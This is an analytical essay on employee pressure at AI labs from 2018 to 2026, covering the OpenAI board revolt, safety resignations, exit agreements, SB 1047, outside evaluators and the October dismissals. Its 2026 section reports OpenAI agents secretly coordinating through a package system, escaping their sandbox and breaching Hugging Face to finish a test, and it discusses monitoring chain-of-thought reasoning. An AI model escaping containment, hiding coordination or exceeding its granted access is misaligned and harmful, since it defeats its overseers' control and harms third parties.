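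The threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had promised jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted them, and the chief executive of Salesforce, a software company, had publicly offered to match their salaries. Employees who wanted a lab to slow down would be unlikely to get such offers, because most companies that could afford to hire them would want them to build AI.

The remaining directors were at first willing to test whether employees would really quit. Within five days of the firing, Altman was chief executive again and three of the four directors who had removed him had lost their seats. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, so the staff did not get quite everything they had demanded.

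Investors were pushing in the same direction. Some considered writing down their OpenAI shares to zero, which would have made it harder for the company to raise money, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Others explored legal action. A Fortune (2023) journalist understood that a venture-capital firm had helped draft the employees' petition. But investors also had reason to fear staff leaving. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that he had been "very worried" about employees leaving en masse, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*. It is unclear whether either group would have succeeded alone.

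### Why almost everyone signed

Money was one reason. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. After the firing, the main buyer put the deal on hold and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Many staff did not want to work at Microsoft, which they considered bureaucratic, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). For them, the threat was a way to get Altman back and save the share sale.

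Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, gave several other reasons in an interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Employees heard that the only options were Altman's immediate return or the company's destruction. Some loved their teams or cared about their work. Others were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics and he might soon be in charge again. Refusing to sign would also have become more conspicuous as more people signed, and colleagues called some of those who hesitated to plead with them.

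Toner was defending her own decision, but later testimony supports part of her account. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, distrusted Altman and said he had been "creating chaos". She still wanted him to stay because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed, as Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) reported. He also had a financial reason to want the company to survive, since he owned shares that he valued at about $7 billion by the time of the trial.

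The directors never told the staff that Altman was making AI more dangerous, so the employees who revolted were not deciding whether to be careful with AI. Bret Taylor, who later chaired the board, said that outside lawyers who reviewed the events found that the firing was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner did connect the firing to safety. She accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, but she said so publicly only months later, too late to affect who signed.

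Toner also thought that even destroying OpenAI might "align with the mission", according to Fortune (2023). An employee could accept this in principle if the company were endangering humanity, but still want evidence before giving up their job and savings, and the board offered almost none.

Worry about existential risk does not seem to have kept many people from signing. Only 23 employees did not sign, and Sutskever, who did, was co-leading OpenAI's research on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In the worked calculation's terms, the staff had a very high chance of affecting a decision, but it is unclear whether the effect was good. Outreach that had only made them more afraid of AI would not have helped them judge whether Altman or the board was more likely to keep it safe.

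### The safety researchers who left OpenAI

Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. They had co-led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. The company had said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

Within days of their announcements, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved some of its members elsewhere, according to NBC Los Angeles. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company had also not given the team the computing power it had promised, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI later told US senators that the pledge had covered safety work across the company. By late August, eight more researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

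Leike wanted safety to matter more at OpenAI, but no single decision could have satisfied him, and by resigning he had already given up his main leverage. OpenAI formed a new Safety and Security Committee that month, with Altman as a member, but did not restore the team. The resignations may have helped end the team by leaving it without leaders, or the company's neglect of the work may have caused both.

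There was little sign that many others would follow. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said in June that most employees seemed content and that jobs at OpenAI were still highly sought after. That fits the argument that worried employees should stay because a lab can replace them if they quit.

### The secret exit agreements

OpenAI did give way that month on the terms it imposed on people who left. On 17 May the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars, according to the passage that Willison (2024) quoted.

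The provision about shares dated from 2019. It remained secret until Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, left without signing. Other former employees gave Vox their exit documents.

Altman apologised the day after the article appeared and said he had not known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published company documents that contained similar terms and bore his signature. The same day, he and two other executives answered questions about the agreements at a weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May OpenAI confirmed that it had removed the wording from its standard contract and was releasing most former employees from their promises.

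Former staff made the story possible through Kokotajlo's refusal and the leaked documents, but publication seems to have caused the reversal. The threat had been in place for about five years, and OpenAI abandoned it six days after the first article. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, but the company announced no change until the press had reported it.

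Current employees were furious, which probably added to the pressure, but the article had prompted their anger. Their anger and the bad publicity came in the same week, so their effects can't be measured separately. OpenAI also had other reasons to back down. A Californian employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual", so the company might have had trouble defending it in court. And since OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, it lost very little by giving up the power to do so.

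### "A Right to Warn"

Kokotajlo and 12 others soon asked for much more. In June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the dangers of AI ranged from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people have already earned
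- to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mainly cover illegal conduct, and many of the dangers of AI were not yet regulated.

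Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to TIME. Only five still worked at a lab. Four were at OpenAI and withheld their names, and the fifth was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The group was too small to threaten to disrupt a company's work, so it relied on publicity and on endorsements from the famous researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

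It is hard to find a concession that resulted from the letter. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms 12 days earlier. According to The Decoder, it also already had an anonymous hotline for complaints, but the signatories wanted a channel independent of the company. No frontier lab appears to have adopted all four principles.

### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have given whistleblowers the protection that companies would not. Any developer that spent more than $100 million training an AI model would also have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have let the state sue a developer whose failure to take precautions led to a catastrophe.

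On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Many signatories were therefore contradicting a current or former employer. Anthropic had said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

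Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. The signatories could offer him expertise but had no leverage over him, since a walkout would have hurt their employers, several of which wanted a veto anyway. Newsom also heard from opponents of the bill, including large companies, investors and members of Congress from his own party, such as Nancy Pelosi.

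The letter may still have helped bring about SB 53, a narrower law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It protects certain lab employees who report catastrophic risks. But Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice after the veto, and their report probably influenced the new law more than the letter did.

### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which its non-profit would give up control of the business. The former employees who objected wanted the non-profit to keep the power its board had used to fire Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff had helped to reverse that firing.

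In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a US judge to let them take part in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to Sina's *OpenAI前员工怒批奥尔特曼满口谎言！12人要求追随马斯克参与诉讼* (2026). They accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (2025) reports that former employees also wrote to California's attorney general, calling OpenAI's restructuring plan a "palpable threat" to that mission. They could no longer put pressure on the company by withdrawing their labour, but they knew first-hand what it had promised its staff, and they could appeal to officials with legal authority over charities.

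On 5 May, less than two weeks after the open letter, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. It completed the restructuring in October. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Formally, this gave the objectors a large part of what they wanted, but almost all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the two boards were unlikely to disagree often. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) still described OpenAI as having become a for-profit company.

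OpenAI said it changed its plan after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both attorneys general could have tried to block the original plan, and they might have objected to it without help from former staff. Charities had also campaigned against it. Musk's lawsuit put further pressure on the company, although a jury rejected it in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

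### Clear requests and broad ones

| Year | What people asked for | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cancel Google's Maven contract | about 4,000 signatories; a dozen resignations | Google did not renew it |
| 2018 | Never build warfare technology | the same people | A narrower promise, which Google removed in 2025 |
| 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace OpenAI's board | 747 of 770 employees | Altman returned; three of four directors left |
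| 2024 | Give safety a higher priority at OpenAI | Leike and others who resigned | OpenAI formed a committee but disbanded the Superalignment team |
| 2024 | End OpenAI's secret exit terms | Kokotajlo, people who leaked documents, angry staff | OpenAI dropped them within a week of exposure |
| 2024 | Four protections for people who warn of risks | 13 current and former employees | No lab appears to have adopted all four |
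| 2024 | Sign SB 1047 | more than 100 current and former employees | Newsom vetoed it |
| 2025 | Keep OpenAI under non-profit control | 12 former employees in court; others by letter | The non-profit kept formal control |

Yes-or-no requests did better than requests for a general change of attitude. Of the five yes-or-no requests in the table, only the one about SB 1047 failed outright. The broad requests led to a promise that Google later withdrew, a committee that included the chief executive, and no visible change.

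The Google campaign offers the fairest comparison of clear and broad requests, because the same employees made both in one letter. The clear request concerned the Maven contract, and everyone could see whether Google had renewed it. They also asked for a policy on warfare technology, but Google could choose its wording, and people needed to keep defending the policy for years after the protest ended.

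But the clear requests that succeeded also required the companies to give up fairly little. Google could look for other military work, OpenAI could do without its exit terms, and Altman's return pleased OpenAI's investors. None of these campaigns asked a lab to delay a particular model or stop a training run, which could mean giving up far more. SB 1047 would have imposed lasting obligations on the labs, and it failed even though the decision was a simple yes or no.

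Broad pressure may also achieve things that nobody can trace. If Leike's resignation made one manager at OpenAI take an alarming test result more seriously, outsiders would probably never hear of it. Press coverage leaves out many private successes and failures.

The number of people involved does not reliably predict the result. More than 100 people signed in support of SB 1047, which still failed, while one researcher's refusal and some leaked documents helped end a five-year-old policy. Numbers mattered in the Maven campaign and the revolt against OpenAI's board, where staff could threaten to leave. In the disputes over the exit terms and the restructuring, a few people succeeded by giving information to a journalist or supporting a case before officials with legal power over the company. General outreach is better suited to gathering enough staff for a mass threat to leave, whereas a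 few people with the right documents may need only a good lawyer or reporter.

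## Staff pressure and company decisions in 2026

None of the staff campaigns between 2018 and 2025 asked a lab to slow down AI development. Employees at several labs did in the summer of 2026, and by mid-September Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all said they were in favour of slowing down. Their companies' next actions are easier to establish than the reasons for them.

### The Hugging Face incident

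On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, much of the activity came from a research model the company had never released.

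Hundreds of the models were running as agents, able to take actions on their own. They used an internal system for storing software packages as a message board to share technical information. They then exploited a previously unknown flaw in that system to reach the internet, where they found exposed login details for Hugging Face. Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the systems Hugging Face uses to process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for information that would help them complete the test.

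The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, but there had been two warning signs. In May, agents used the package system to send each other messages, and in early July they broke into it and caused an outage. OpenAI continued testing after both incidents, whereas Larsen's imagined employee stopped a training run after one alarming result. OpenAI detected the attack only on 19 July, six days after it had ended.

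Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the companies were building AI too quickly, according to a *New York Times* report carried by *The Irish Times*. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

OpenAI agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, investigate the incident. OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that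 worked with METR.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material to read that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered the agents significantly less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR published its report on 26 August.

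The report shocked people including Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned publicly on 8 September, accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly. He later described his change of mind as mostly gradual and emotional until "it kind of snapped", so the report may only have completed a change that was already under way. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, had left Anthropic two weeks earlier and said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

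Over the next few days, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta discussed Coxon's warning in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Six people told the *New York Times* that some employees were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. In a meeting that week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and that he hoped such voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that Altman also worried that competitors would not want to coordinate.

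On Saturday 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He did not mean that they should stop training. He wanted them to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and to have outsiders confirm that they had done so. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, similar to an employee's.
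- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law makes it difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

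Amodei's reasoning resembles Larsen and colleagues' 2022 case for buying time, including their view that time gained late is the most valuable. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous system might behave. In his view, researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

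Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with "employee-like access". Elon Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei too, but President Trump dismissed the warnings as hoaxes and said that slowing down would give ground to China, according to TecnoAndroid's *GPT-6 Sol e Luna*.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions, but METR may challenge them publicly without revealing what they cover. The METR employees still cannot access customer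 data, legally privileged documents or model architecture.

Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A worried employee can therefore talk to an outsider who can publish, an option the engineers at Morton Thiokol did not have until after the Challenger accident.

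Anthropic did not offer these terms at first, but became more flexible during the negotiations. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its findings.

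On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All but METR were new to this kind of work inside the company. The four have much narrower access than METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Lab | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture or customer data |
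| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | One training run, with a second project not yet agreed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about unreleased models |
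| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell far short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

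OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed this voluntary agreement in late September and accepted independent evaluation. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

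### Whether development slowed

Evaluators can check whether a lab has slowed down, but they do not slow it down themselves. The only reported slowdowns came earlier. According to Nolan, both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps by 9 September to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. OpenAI's pause cannot have covered all of its training for long, because on 28 August, two days after METR published its report, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it was about to release.

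On 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* described them as similar in performance to existing models at lower cost. Between 7 October and 18 November, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models, bringing their total for the year to 44, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). That is about two a week, compared with fewer than one a week before October. The 12 included new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

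Counting releases is a poor way to measure progress, though. Sullivan's *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026) found that Anthropic had released a leading model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days by September, while OpenAI's interval had lengthened slightly, from 46 days to 51. But the time between entirely new flagships had barely changed at either company. Labs often turn one large advance into several cheaper or more specialised products, and they time releases to please customers and investors. A flagship released in November may also result from decisions made before September.

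METR's own measurements show rapid progress. METR tracks how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that models can complete half the time, and on 20 November it reported that this time was doubling about every 3.6 months. Progress could still have slowed since the essay. At the reported rate, the time would grow by only about 55% between 12 September and 20 November, so even a complete halt in September would be hard to detect from the few models released since.

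The releases broke no promise, because neither company had promised to slow down alone. Altman's offer depended on his rivals, and Amodei put limits on the rate of progress in the second step of his plan, which needed other companies and probably the government. But there is no public evidence that the labs have agreed on a slower pace.

Such an agreement would be easier to check if labs measured progress in the same way. According to Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published some of the company's internal training curves in November and suggested that labs pace themselves by a common measure, how well a model predicts text.

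### How much the staff contributed

Nolan wrote that the two companies paused training partly in response to the concerns behind the July statement. This is the most direct claim that staff changed what a lab did, but she did not describe how either company decided to pause.

The timing in September also suggests that staff mattered. Coxon resigned on a Tuesday, and by Saturday the heads of both companies he had worked for were calling for a slower pace. But Altman said that Saturday that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so the discussion there had started before the resignation. Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. So had Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. Staff did not have to persuade these executives, who had already asked for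 a slower pace.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, and neither was pressure from employees. He said that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that after the Hugging Face incident he feared a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take control of computers across the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His account does not rule out staff pressure, because a chief executive has little reason to admit giving in to it.

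But staff may have influenced him indirectly. His essay took its title and central idea of pacing from the employees' statement. He also linked to METR's investigation when he described the agents as a fanatically devoted collective. Korbak had argued inside OpenAI for letting METR see more, and if his efforts improved the investigation, one well-placed employee helped supply evidence that persuaded the head of a rival lab. Similarly, in the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit terms, a few people with the right documents achieved more than much larger groups.

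Politicians were pressing the companies at the same time. After Coxon resigned, Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations into the technology. In November the state of California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 in which the company had lost control of its AI. OpenAI announced its four assessors the same week. This political pressure came partly from staff, because Coxon's warning helped draw politicians' attention, but the politicians might well have reacted to the hacking without him.

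Some of the changes may have been coming anyway. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, months before the attack on Hugging Face, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Letting METR's staff work inside Anthropic went much further, but the companies had already accepted the principle of outside access.

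Dated internal records would help to separate these causes. If Amodei had drafted most of his essay by 7 September, or Anthropic had already offered METR similar terms, Coxon's resignation cannot have been the main reason. If the drafts changed after employees spoke to Amodei, those employees probably deserve some of the credit. California's lawsuit might force OpenAI to disclose such records, as Musk's lawsuit produced testimony about the 2023 revolt.

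Comparing companies would help less. Models from Anthropic and Google had also evaded controls during cybersecurity tests. If the incidents alone explained the reforms, labs with similar incidents should have responded similarly, however worried their staff were. Anthropic, where the largest share of staff signed the July statement, gave its evaluators more access than OpenAI did. But its leaders had also long presented it as the more cautious company, and that reputation attracts worried staff. With so few labs to compare, nobody can tell whether the leaders or the staff were the reason for the greater access.

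A better test is a request that OpenAI's employees made that summer, before politicians or the public had taken any interest in it.

### A request that came from staff alone

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it to see whether a model is planning something harmful, and OpenAI learned much of what it knows about the Hugging Face incident this way. A model that did more of its reasoning without writing it down would be harder to monitor.

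In the summer of 2026, Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Mikita Balesni, an OpenAI safety researcher, posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. The request was specific and reached people who could act on it, as Wentworth would have advised.

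At the start of September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which passes information through some of its layers more than once before it writes anything. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that this appears to make a model more capable for its size. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety documentation that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning. Pachocki replied to critics that the chain of computation behind each piece of text was no more than twice as long as in the 2023 model GPT-4. He said he too was worried about losing the ability to monitor models, and soon published an essay about it.

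The employees got agreement in principle, but OpenAI released Astra. They probably asked too late to affect it, since it must have been nearly finished by August, so later models will be a fairer test of staff pressure. But nearly all the pressure in this case came from staff, and they achieved much less than the companies conceded on evaluators, which politicians also wanted.

### The October dismissals

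On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. According to Mint, the company suspected them of revealing its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as that researcher. Some of the three's messages to him on the encrypted app Signal had been set to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three, and on 1 October it confirmed that it had parted with three people.

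Each reported a different explanation. Korbak said OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni said he heard it was because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the monitoring proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from it first. Wang said the only reason she received was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters.

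OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed the full statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who wrote that the investigation had found a serious breach beyond anything the three had described. They added that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company said that using Signal without approval was not the only reason, but it has not published the others, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

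OpenAI's account has some support, because the researchers had openly criticised the company before and kept their jobs. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10%.

On the other side, OpenAI gave the three employees different explanations and, they say, put none of them in writing. It had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says the company used a pretext to fire him after he took security concerns to its board. Understanding AI points out that a company that had punished staff for their warnings would have strong reasons to deny it. The public cannot settle the dispute without seeing what the investigation found.

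The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. In the worked calculation, this fear lowers d, the chance that a concerned employee affects a decision, and it does so at the company where a lot of information about the danger originates.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, protect open discussion with safety researchers elsewhere, and set clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations. When it announced its assessors in November, all three described the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that in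 his last week he had asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating for access Altman had already promised, and that nobody had a good answer.

### Attempts to organise

Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It had begun as an informal side project to win stronger safeguards and help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin encouraged people thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed.

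In November, Scott Alexander argued for organising on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, mainly because top researchers are hard to replace. He did not think they needed an official union, because US labour law also gives some protection to informal groups. An employer cannot legally dismiss people for joining such a group, discussing it or planning joint demands, or for striking over working conditions.

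Many safety demands also concern working conditions. Alexander's examples included whistleblower protection, audits and the size of safety teams. Self-improving AI would threaten researchers' own jobs, so he thought opposing it might attract colleagues who do not fear extinction. He also suggested that staff demand independent evaluators with employee-level access by a fixed date. That would turn a promise from September into the kind of clear request that did best in earlier campaigns.

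Executives might also benefit from organised employees, even without the agreements between rival labs' staff that Alexander hoped for. A company's promises are hard to believe when nobody inside can enforce them, and organised employees could object publicly if the company broke one.

The legal protection has large gaps. Alexander explained that the law counts a general disaster as a workplace issue only if it would harm the workplace more than everything else, so staff who went on strike purely over existential risk could lose their jobs. Even during a protected strike, a company can hire permanent replacements. An official union would have stronger bargaining rights but less freedom to campaign on matters beyond the workplace. US labour law also generally excludes supervisors, who may include senior researchers who lead teams.

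Alexander thought these gaps mattered little, because a company would not want to dismiss dozens of top researchers and face the publicity. The October dismissals give some reason to doubt this. OpenAI removed three well-known safety researchers at once, during a national argument about AI safety, and released its next flagship on schedule six weeks later. Losing them did not threaten its products as losing the engineers who train its models would. Scarcity protects safety staff much better if capabilities researchers are willing to strike with them.

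Alexander thought the accusations against the three were probably false and that a union would have made OpenAI more careful about dismissing them. A union might have forced the company to explain the dismissals, but it could not have protected anyone who really had shared trade secrets. Staff who work with outside evaluators will continue to risk dismissal on those grounds until their employers set clear rules.

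Alexander recommended Psst, a non-profit that gives technology workers confidential legal advice, to people who intend to report wrongdoing or resign. Psst can help them decide whether to threaten to leave unless the company makes a particular change, and how to attract attention if they go. Alexander warned that employees acting alone are easy to catch. Companies may check how often each person opened a document that later leaked, since someone agonising over it will probably have read it several times.

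They can also look for anyone who complained internally about the same subject. So an employee who raises a concern with a manager, as most advocates of staff pressure would advise, is easier to identify if the manager ignores it and the story later reaches the press. METR's presence at Anthropic may reduce this problem by giving staff an approved outsider to tell. OpenAI's staff have no equivalent, because the company chooses which of them Apollo may interview.
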